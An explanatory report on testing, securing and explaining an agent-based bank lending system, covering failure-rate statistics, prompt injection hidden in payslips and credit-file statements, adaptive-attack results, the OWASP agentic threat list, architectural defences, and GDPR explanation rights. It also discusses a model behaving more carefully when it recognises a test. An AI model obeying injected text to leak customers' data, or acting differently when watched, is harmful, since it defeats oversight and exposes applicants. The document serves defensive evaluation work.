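Dependence between the parts seems to matter more than their number. Anthropic found that swarms of agents could search for software bugs in parallel, because a bug that one agent missed did not spoil another's work. Coordination became much harder when agents had to build on each other's results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, concludes that splitting the work is easiest to justify when the agents really differ, for example in their permissions, models or owners.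 The bank might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy from a second agent if using one keeps the letter tool away from the drafting agent.

### What a component test can certify

A component test is evidence that a specific version of a component will give acceptable outputs at the measured rate, as long as its inputs are like those in the test. Adding another component to the system can change those inputs, so the result may no longer apply even though the tested component hasn't changed. For example, if a summariser passed a test on payslips and bank statements, that result doesn't show how well it will work when another component adds a note about taxi drivers to the same documents.

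How much a test proves also depends on the part. A tester can try every value of the approval field that the guardrail reads, including a missing one. If only officers can fill in the field, the result holds whichever model wrote the letter. The bureau lookup is nearly as easy to test, if the request names the right person. The language model is the hardest part to certify because it accepts any text, and most additions to the system change the text it receives. A test of the memory store also goes out of date as new notes accumulate.

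Even with perfect records of separate tests, the bank has to run the parts together to find out whether their failures fall on the same applicants, whether each part correctly interprets instructions from the one before, and what an agent does after reading another agent's work. Component tests are still useful because they can rule out a bad part early and help locate the fault when a full run fails. To know when a test result no longer applies, the bank should record the kinds of text in the input, as well as the version and connections it would ask a supplier about.

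## How much testing does an added component need?

When a bank adds a letter tool to its lending system, it must decide how many tests to run, on which parts, and when to repeat them. These choices depend mainly on how much harm a failure would do and whether ordinary software can prevent it. A clumsy sentence in a letter does little harm, so a few dozen test letters may be enough. A refusal letter that no officer approved is much worse, because the bank cannot recall it. To rule that out, the bank needs either thousands of clean runs or a software rule that blocks such letters whatever the model does.

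Singapore published guidance on testing agents on 14 October 2026. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that testers using IMDA's starter kit check which tools an agent used, what information it read, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Singtel. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Singapore also accredited its first five AI testing firms that day. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific competencies, so a bank that hires one of these firms should ask whether the firm's accreditation covers testing agents.

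### Four levels of testing

Testers can check a new component at four levels: on its own, together with the components it exchanges data with, in a complete simulated run, and in limited live use. The table gives one test of the letter tool at each level.

| Level | Test | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Letter tool alone | Send the tool the same request twice, as software might after a timeout. Only one letter should go out. | Duplicate letters |
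| Interface with the decision record | Record every outcome an officer can choose, including "approved for a lower amount", and compare each letter with the record. | A partial approval that becomes a full one |
| Whole run in simulation | Process an application that no officer has decided, with a staff note in the file that the customer is waiting. The system must send nothing and refer the file to an officer. | A letter sent without authority |
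| Limited live use | Hold the letters for the first 200 real applications in a queue until an officer has compared each one with the file. | Cases the simulation left out, such as joint applicants with different addresses |

The first two tests don't involve the language model, so a computer can repeat them thousands of times at almost no cost, but they can't show whether the model will call a working tool at the wrong moment. The bank needs whole runs of the agent to test that, and these are slower and more expensive. IMDA advises firms to make the test environment as close to production as possible, but to weigh realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. The bank could use the real letter software with a mailbox that only testers can open, and invented credit reports for invented applicants.

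The simulated test in the table covers something the system must refuse to do. The bank should run it twice, once with the guardrail on and once with it off. If no letter goes out with the guardrail on, the system as a whole handled that case safely. The run without the guardrail shows whether the model tried to send the letter, and therefore how much the bank relies on that one safeguard. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), an earlier guide for simpler applications such as chatbots, recommends the same kind of comparison with and without a component. The bank also needs a matching test in which an officer has approved a refusal and the letter must go out, because a system that never sent anything would pass the first test.

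At every level, testers should check the steps as well as the result. IMDA points out that an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still give the right answer, but it may well get the next one wrong. In Google's trial with Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the form did not need. According to IMDA, the agent's logged reasoning sometimes classed the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that everything provided had to be included. These two mistakes call for different instructions, and a tester could not have told them apart from the finished form alone.

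### Why one pass is weak evidence

An agent system's behaviour varies from run to run, so passing a test once proves less than it would for conventional software. A system that mishandles a particular application in 30% of runs will still pass a single test on it 70% of the time.

Researchers repeat each test and report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k = pᵏ. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵). Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the same system and five attempts, it is 99.999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts and keep a good one, but it is no use for a tool that sends letters, because a bad letter can't be discarded once it is sent.

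Two systems with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose system A handles 90 of 100 test applications correctly every time and the other ten wrongly every time, while system B has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any application. Both average 90% success. Over five attempts, A succeeds every time on 90% of the applications and B on only about 59%. B's failures follow no pattern, but the bank can study A's ten failures and send similar files to a person. It should also check whether those ten come from one group of applicants.

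The bank needs to know more than the average, even though it normally processes each application only once. With system B, the outcome for a particular applicant depends partly on chance, so two people with identical finances could get different decisions, and an auditor who reran a disputed case might not get the same result.

Running a task a few times gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. Ali and colleagues propose that banks run each task several times and report a 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true success rate that works reasonably well with small samples. If all five of five attempts succeed, the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

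### Consistency and capability

More capable models do not automatically behave more consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

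They scored consistency of outcome by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System A would score 1 and system B 0.64. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did. There were moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on the general ones. Some of the detailed results bear directly on what a bank should test:

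- Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.
- Most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions.
- Recent models broke rules less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

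The researchers turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, but results still varied, partly because of how servers carry out the calculations. A bank therefore can't make a hosted model fully repeatable by turning off random sampling.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software harness, so they don't predict how any of the models would behave in lending. Greater capability must also improve consistency eventually, since a model that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would score at least 0.96 for consistency. But the results are a good reason to repeat the consistency tests when a better model arrives. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, and set them higher for agents that act without review. On that view, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task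 in ten may be a useful assistant to an officer but should not send letters by itself.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than one letter in 1,000 states the wrong outcome. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance is 5%, and at any higher rate a clean series of that length would be even less likely. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q.

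| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The bank's earlier target, that the summary omits a debt in at most one file in 500, takes about 1,500 such runs. As good practice, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are reasonable for finding common faults, but a component that passes 50 tests could still fail in one case in 17.

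IMDA also understates the number of tests needed to find rare faults. It says roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The bank would need about 30,000 prompts for 95% confidence and about 92,000 for 99.99%.

The system also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that fails on average once in 3,000 runs is three times better than the bank requires, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the bank would have to plan for about 4,700 runs to support the same claim. If the bank fixes the fault, it has to restart the count for the new version.

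The runs also have to be independent and resemble the bank's real applications. If testers process 30 applications 100 times each, they learn a lot about those 30 but much less about a type of payslip that is not among them. In the worst case, testers learn no more about new applicants from these 3,000 runs than they would from 30, which gives a bound of about 10%.

Ali and colleagues propose rejecting any platform that takes even one irreversible action outside its permissions during testing. The rule is sensible, but the bank also has to decide how many actions to test, because a platform that takes no unsafe actions in 100 could still have an unsafe action rate of 3%.

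For the worst failures, changing the design is usually better than running more tests. For example, the guardrail that blocks unapproved refusal letters needs no new test when the model changes, as long as only officers can record an approval. The bank can then use its thousands of test runs to look for faults that no fixed rule can catch, such as a letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal.

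### When the model changes every month

A clean series is evidence about the version the bank tested. If the supplier updates the model monthly and the bank repeats all 3,000 runs each time, that is 36,000 runs a year. The computing may be affordable, but somebody has to check the results. At five minutes per file, each monthly round takes 250 hours. That adds up to 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs.

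Live use does not provide the evidence quickly enough either. A bank that handles 500 applications a month and sees no failures can claim an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate by the time the next version arrives. It could add the clean runs from earlier months only by assuming that the update made nothing worse, which is what the test is meant to establish. The bank should therefore first freeze the model version for as long as the supplier allows, since skipping some updates would reduce the testing.

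Firms can also be selective about regression tests, which check that what worked before a change still works after it. IMDA recommends that firms define which changes trigger a review and sort them into categories. A bank could rank its tests by the harm a failure would cause and by how likely the change is to affect the result. After changing a letter template, it would test the letters but probably not the bureau lookup. A new model version affects everything the model reads or writes, so the bank would start with refusals, unusual documents and cases that failed before. It could leave out the duplicate-letter test, which doesn't involve the model.

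For example, the bank might repeat the full 3,000 runs once a quarter and do 600 in each of the other eight months. Half of the 600 would be high-risk cases and half a random sample of the full set. The total would be 16,800 runs a year, less than half of 36,000.

This saving weakens the evidence between full tests. Three hundred random runs without a failure support an upper bound of only 1% on the failure rate. A version that failed on one ordinary application in 300 would pass all 300 runs 37% of the time, though the high-risk cases might expose it. Selection also relies on the bank's forecast of what a change will affect, which will sometimes be wrong because the components share the model's input. The random half of the sample is there to catch effects the bank didn't foresee, so a bank under pressure to save time should be reluctant to cut it.

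Another way to save work is to run the old and new versions on the same applications and have staff read only the files where the results differ. This catches most of what an update breaks but misses faults that both versions share.

### Graders, test cases and models that recognise a test

Few banks will have people read thousands of test results, so most will use automated graders. Fixed rules work well when there is a definite fact to check, such as whether a letter left the outgoing mail system. Judging whether a letter clearly explains a refusal usually takes another language model. IMDA warns that language models used as graders can be inconsistent from run to run, may give longer answers higher grades and can share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. It advises firms to have experts check a sample of the grades.

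Even a fairly good grader makes errors that increase the testing needed. If it misses one failure in five, the bank needs about 3,750 runs marked clean to support a bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. If it also wrongly fails 1% of good letters, those runs will produce nearly 40 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one before the bank can call the series clean.

The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks. The agents also seemed better at judging their own chances, because some of their confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. A bank that uses its officers' past decisions as the key will have a similar problem, since the officers made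 mistakes and may have treated some groups unfairly.

Test cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. Invented payslips are usually complete and legible, and developers word requests in ways they expect the system to understand. Since many models are sensitive to rewording, the bank should include requests as its officers type them, along with poor scans and files with missing pages. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of methods, notes that decisions about deploying an agent can vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. The bank should settle all three before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose the combination that lets the system pass.

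Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. An applicant called "Test Person 14" or a credit bureau that answers instantly could reveal the simulation. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, recommends realistic tasks and tools partly for this reason, though it says only that they could "potentially" reduce the chance of a model noticing. If the model is more careful in tests than in live use, the test runs no longer represent live use, and the 3/n bound does not apply to it.

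More runs of the same simulation will not solve this problem. The bank can look for it by comparing a rate it can measure in both simulation and live use, such as how often the system refers a file to an officer. If the system refers 6% of simulated files but only 2% of similar live ones, the bank should find out why before it lets the letter tool work unattended, even if all 3,000 simulated runs were clean.

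## What does each new tool or connection add to a security review?

A bank that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure knows roughly how often its letter tool fails on ordinary applications. It knows much less about the failures an applicant could cause deliberately, because that person can search for an unusual document that makes the tool fail and then submit it. A security review therefore covers what somebody could achieve on purpose, however unlikely it is to happen by accident.

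A new tool can help an attacker by bringing in text that the model then obeys, or by letting the model act on what it has read. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand conclude in their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that every component widens the attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can affect a system.

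### Text that the model obeys

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. If somebody types a command into the surname field of a well-built form, the program stores it as text and doesn't run it. Agents generally lack that separation. The US standards agency NIST explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that the developer's trusted instructions and the documents for the task usually reach the model as one input. Developers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the documents but doesn't rule it out.

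Prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a payslip, exploits this weakness. The attacker needs no password or access to the bank's computers, and the officer using the system may notice nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers usually had to hide the attack as well as carry it out. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to find urgent emails. The successful attack made it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

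A reliable supplier can also pass on text written by someone unreliable. British borrowers can add a statement of up to 200 words to their credit file, for example to explain a missed payment. A bank that completely trusts the credit bureau may therefore still receive a paragraph written by the applicant.

A tool can influence the model without ever running, because the model reads a description of each available tool before choosing one. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a reviewer should read the description as well as the code.

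### Three tools that pass separately

Suppose the bank lets document retrieval search past loan files, so that the model can compare similar cases. A different reviewer checks each of three parts:

- The past-file search reads private records, but it cannot send anything outside the bank.
- The document reader takes in whatever applicants upload, but it has no access to other customers' records.
- The letter tool sends text out, but only to the applicant's own address.

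All three pass review. But an applicant could upload a file whose hidden text leads the model to search the past files and copy another customer's debts into her letter. Each part would still be doing what its reviewer approved. The guardrail would not prevent this, because an officer had approved the refusal and the guardrail checks nothing else.

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta published a similar design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should do no more than two of the following within one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision,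 such as a person's approval.

To apply the rule, the reviewer only needs to record which of the three properties each component has and check whether the system as a whole has all three. With nine components, this avoids having to examine each of the 84 possible groups of three.

| Component | Private data | Outsiders' text | Sends or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Yes | Yes | No |
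| Past-file search | Yes | Yes, old files contain uploads | No |
| Credit bureau lookup | Yes | Yes, the borrower's statement | Yes, it sends personal data to the bureau |
| Memory | Yes | Yes, if notes repeat what documents say | Yes, it affects later runs |
| Letter tool | No | No | Yes |

On a strict reading of the rule, the bureau lookup alone breaks it, but the risk of a leak is small because only the bureau receives the request. The letter tool is riskier because an attacker can be the recipient. The bank could remove one part of the combination by limiting the file search to the current applicant, so that the model has nobody else's data to leak. It could also build letters from fixed sentences, or have an officer read every letter. The officer's review is the weakest of these protections because it depends on the officer's attention.

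Memory complicates any rule that applies to a single session. Text from a payslip in March could end up in a stored note and influence the agent in June, when another customer's file is open. The bank should therefore treat stored notes as text from outsiders unless fixed software wrote them.

The rule is also aimed mainly at leaks and unauthorised actions. An applicant who only wants a loan doesn't need other people's data. Hidden text that makes the summary overstate her income could work even on the first version of the lending system, which had no tools. To catch that, the bank has to check the figures against the payslips in some other way.

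ASD's ACSC and its partners consider component-level analysis insufficient for agents. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the interactions that could cause them. If the bank starts with the loss of one customer receiving another's data, it reviews all three tools together.

### The OWASP list

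Reviewers also need a wider list of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The examples here apply that list to the lending system.

| OWASP category | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a payslip changes what the model is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The model puts another customer's data in a letter |
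| Identity and privilege abuse | The drafting agent gets a letter sent through the checker |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the bureau connector contains malicious code |
| Unexpected code execution | A calculation tool runs a program hidden in a spreadsheet |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note affects later applicants |
| Insecure communication between agents | Somebody alters a draft on its way to the checker |
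| Cascading failures | One wrong income spreads to the summary, the decision and the letter |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | A confident summary persuades the officer not to open the file |
| Rogue agents | A compromised agent keeps working outside its task |

The list helps a reviewer remember each category, but the bank still has to work out which categories a particular tool makes worse. For instance, the letter tool makes goal hijack much more serious, even though it brings in no new text.

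### Reviewing a new tool, from identity to revocation

Suppose an outside firm supplies the letter tool. The review starts with identity, because the bank cannot limit or trace an agent it cannot recognise. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic key and an entry in a register, and that systems refuse any agent not in it. If the drafter and the checker shared a key, the mail server could not identify which of them had sent a letter.

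The reviewer then decides what the tool may do. It needs to read one decision record and send one letter, and its access can expire once it has done both. To show the danger of broader access, the agencies describe a procurement agent that can reach financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

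As with the guardrail, software outside the model has to enforce these limits. If the mail server accepts only the address in the application record, hidden text cannot redirect an email to another address. The server should also check permission at every call, because a decision made when the system started may be out of date.

Next, the reviewer checks where the software came from. Attackers publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and some tools load new packages while running. The bank should therefore approve a specific version from a known source and ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the tool's components. The contract can require the supplier to announce changes.

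Isolation limits the damage if the tool is faulty anyway. The letter software can run in an environment where it cannot reach the loan files or alter logs. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged firms in August 2026 to sandbox agents this way. The bank then confirms that its own logs record each call, since a supplier's tool may do much of its work on computers the bank does not monitor.

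Finally, staff should practise revocation, which includes cancelling the tool's key, stopping queued letters and sending urgent ones by hand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, though its advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. If the bank restored the letter tool before finding the hidden text, the same leak could happen again.

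ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude a system that reads people's bank statements, even if it passed all these checks. The advice isn't binding, but a bank that goes beyond it should record its reasons.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

In January 2025, NIST published tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to attack. The agent worked in simulated settings from AgentDojo, a public test framework, where it encountered text containing harmful instructions. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British AI institutes then developed new attacks using some of the tasks and tried them on the others. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in settings they weren't designed for, including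 a simulated bank.

Repeating an attack also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have resisted repeated attempts. A bank should therefore look at the result for each harmful action separately, because a low average could hide one action that nearly always succeeds.

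That model is long out of date, but researchers have since found the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When they tailored their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a less resource-intensive adaptive method. One of these, the PIGuard filter, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adapted attacks.

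Models themselves have become much more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Every model failed at least once. The researchers treat these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

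Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A bank would probably notice 200 applications from one person, so limits on repeated attempts are useful. But if the bank uses a publicly available model, an attacker can practise elsewhere and submit only the version that worked. NIST's summary of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

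Gray Swan, which runs the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By autumn, attacks taken from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) examined whether these low rates meant the problem was solved. They built 100 simulated tasks and counted an attack as successful if it made the agent call one unrelated tool with the right details. A stronger automated attacker could still reliably succeed against models that had seemed robust, and all the models resisted less well as the attacker became more capable.

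This result applies more to models than to finished products. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and switched off the protections Google places around Gemini. They found remarkably low resistance in the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, despite their high scores on capability tests. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but may have to rely more on controls outside the model.

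The evidence supports choosing a resistant model and then designing the system on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed.

### What architectural defences guarantee

Some defences leave the model unchanged and limit what it can do if it is misled. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any tool call that would break a rule. Microsoft's FIDES similarly labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces rules about where it may go.

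If the rules and labels are correct, these designs can guarantee that certain actions never happen, however persuasive the hidden text is. In the lending system, a rule could prevent one customer's data from reaching another customer's letter. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the reading model's reports are true. A payslip could still lead it to return the wrong income, and the program would use that figure without breaking any rule.

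The loss of usefulness can be moderate. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss at a particular bank could be larger or smaller. A plan written before the model reads any documents works well when every application needs the same steps, but less well when a payslip mentions a second employer and somebody has to request more evidence.

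The bank can build a simpler version, close to the separation of "Reader" and "Actuator" roles that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend. A reading agent without tools fills in a form with fields for income, employer and dates. Software checks that the income is a number and that the employer appears in a company register. The part that can send letters receives only the completed form. Hidden text could still cause a false entry in the form, but its instructions would no longer reach the part that sends letters.

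Here an extra component makes the system safer, although it adds one more interface to test. It also causes problems for the bank when an application doesn't fit the form. For example, an applicant may enclose a letter explaining that she earned little last year because she was ill. If the form has no field for that, the system has to ignore the letter or refer the file to an officer, and referral is fairer.

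*AutoDojo* found that some defences still protected against adapted attacks, especially those that control the system around the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* agrees that injection in an agent with tools is an authorisation problem, but cautions that researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test defences that control actions, as they did with the earlier filters. A bank should therefore ask a supplier which properties the design enforces in software, and have testers attack the rules themselves. For example, a rule that permits letters to "the applicant's address" gives little protection if the model can change that address.

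### European law and American standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have cybersecurity measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection, but a payslip written to mislead the model fits its description of such inputs.

The planned European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply the detail. Nannini and colleagues expect it to cover where a system enforces privileges, and they argue that this should happen outside the generative model. They also report that the OWASP list came too late for the drafts they examined in January 2026. A bank that follows the finished standard may still need to check its tools against newer lists of threats.

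The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It would normally apply to a letter tool the bank buys and installs, but not to software the bank writes only for itself. Manufacturers must design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and draw up a software bill of materials. As adopted in 2024, the law requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet most other duties from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, if its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection.

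In the United States, NIST's work on agents is voluntary and much of it is unfinished. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry standards, shared protocols for connecting agents, and research on identity and security. That month, NIST also asked how organisations should identify agents and control their access, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which announces a talk NIST scheduled for 10 November on the next steps.

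NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select and adapt security controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, for particular kinds of system. Two of the five planned overlays cover single agents and groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 to use the new federal term for AI. At that date it had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. For now, a bank reviewing a letter tool can take controls on access, logging and suppliers from the general catalogue, but it has to decide for itself how to treat a borrower's statement included in a credit report.

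## What must be explained, and can an agent system explain it?

An applicant, a bank examiner and an engineer may all ask why the lending system refused a loan, and each needs a different answer. The applicant needs reasons she can check and dispute. The examiner needs to know whether the bank followed the law and its own rules, and the engineer needs to find the cause and remove it.

### One refused loan

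Suppose the bank's policy allows debt payments of up to 40% of income. A taxi driver earns €2,600 a month, already pays €700 on other debts and would pay €260 on the new loan. Together, these payments are 37% of her income, so she should qualify. But the system's memory contains the note that taxi drivers overstate their income, so the model counts only €2,210 of her pay, which raises the share to 43%. The system recommends a refusal, the officer agrees and the bank sends the letter.

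| Who asks | What they need | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The facts that counted against her, and what would have changed the result | The bank counted only €2,210 of her income because she drives a taxi. It would have approved the loan at €2,400. |
| Examiner | Which rules and controls applied, who was responsible and how many others were affected | Policy does not allow discounts by occupation. The officer did not compare the figure with the payslips. Another 31 taxi drivers had the same discount. |
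| Engineer | The change that would have prevented the error | The model wrote the note in March, after two files with inflated incomes. Without the note, it counts the full €2,600. |

The bank could easily send her a letter that is true but unhelpful. "Your debt payments are too high for your income" follows from the bank's arithmetic, but she might respond by paying off a debt when she only needed to dispute the discount. The engineer's answer wouldn't satisfy the examiner either, because the examiner would want to know how a system came to write its own lending policy.

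### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

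The lending bank might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, because an officer approved the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) weakened that kind of argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay and passed it to a bank, which refused the loan. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Noerr notes in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* that the court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.

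The court gave two reasons that matter for agent systems, both reported in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. First, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Second, treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the bank that made the decision might not know how the agency had produced the score.

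In the lending system, the ruling applies most directly to the credit bureau. If the bank nearly always refuses people with a low bureau score, the bureau may be making the decision, two or three steps before the officer sees the file. The bureau would then owe the applicant an explanation of the score.

It is less certain that the ruling extends to a component inside the bank, such as a model that rates applicants as low, medium or high. SCHUFA involved separate companies, whereas a bank that runs both the rating and the final approval can't shift responsibility to another company. But the court's point about outcomes still applies. If a low rating nearly always leads to a refusal, the officer's sign-off is weak evidence that a person made the decision. The bank should expect a court to look at the component that determined the outcome, even if other components or people come after it.

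The bank can measure this reliance, but how often officers agree with the rating is a poor measure by itself. Suppose officers refuse 98% of the applicants whom the system rates low. They may be following the rating, or they may be reaching the same view independently. To find out, the bank could hide the rating for a random sample of those files. If officers then refused only 75%, the rating would be determining the outcome in many cases. The bank would need one of the Article 22 exceptions for these decisions, as well as an explanation.

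### What a useful explanation contains

In February 2025 the court considered what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the profile treated her as not creditworthy.

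The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR includes a genuine right to an explanation. A company that automates a decision must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible.

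An agent system's trace contains more or less a detailed description of every step. A bank that sent the taxi driver all the model calls and tool calls from her application would give her more data than she could use and still not meet the standard. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions a more useful approach, which is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The €2,400 in the table is an explanation of this kind.

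The words "actually applied" also rule out the common shortcut of giving a language model the file and the outcome and asking it to write the reasons for a refusal letter. The model will produce fluent reasons that fit the file, but it did not make the decision and may name the wrong factor. The information given to the Austrian customer had a similar fault, since it did not match the profile that led to the refusal.

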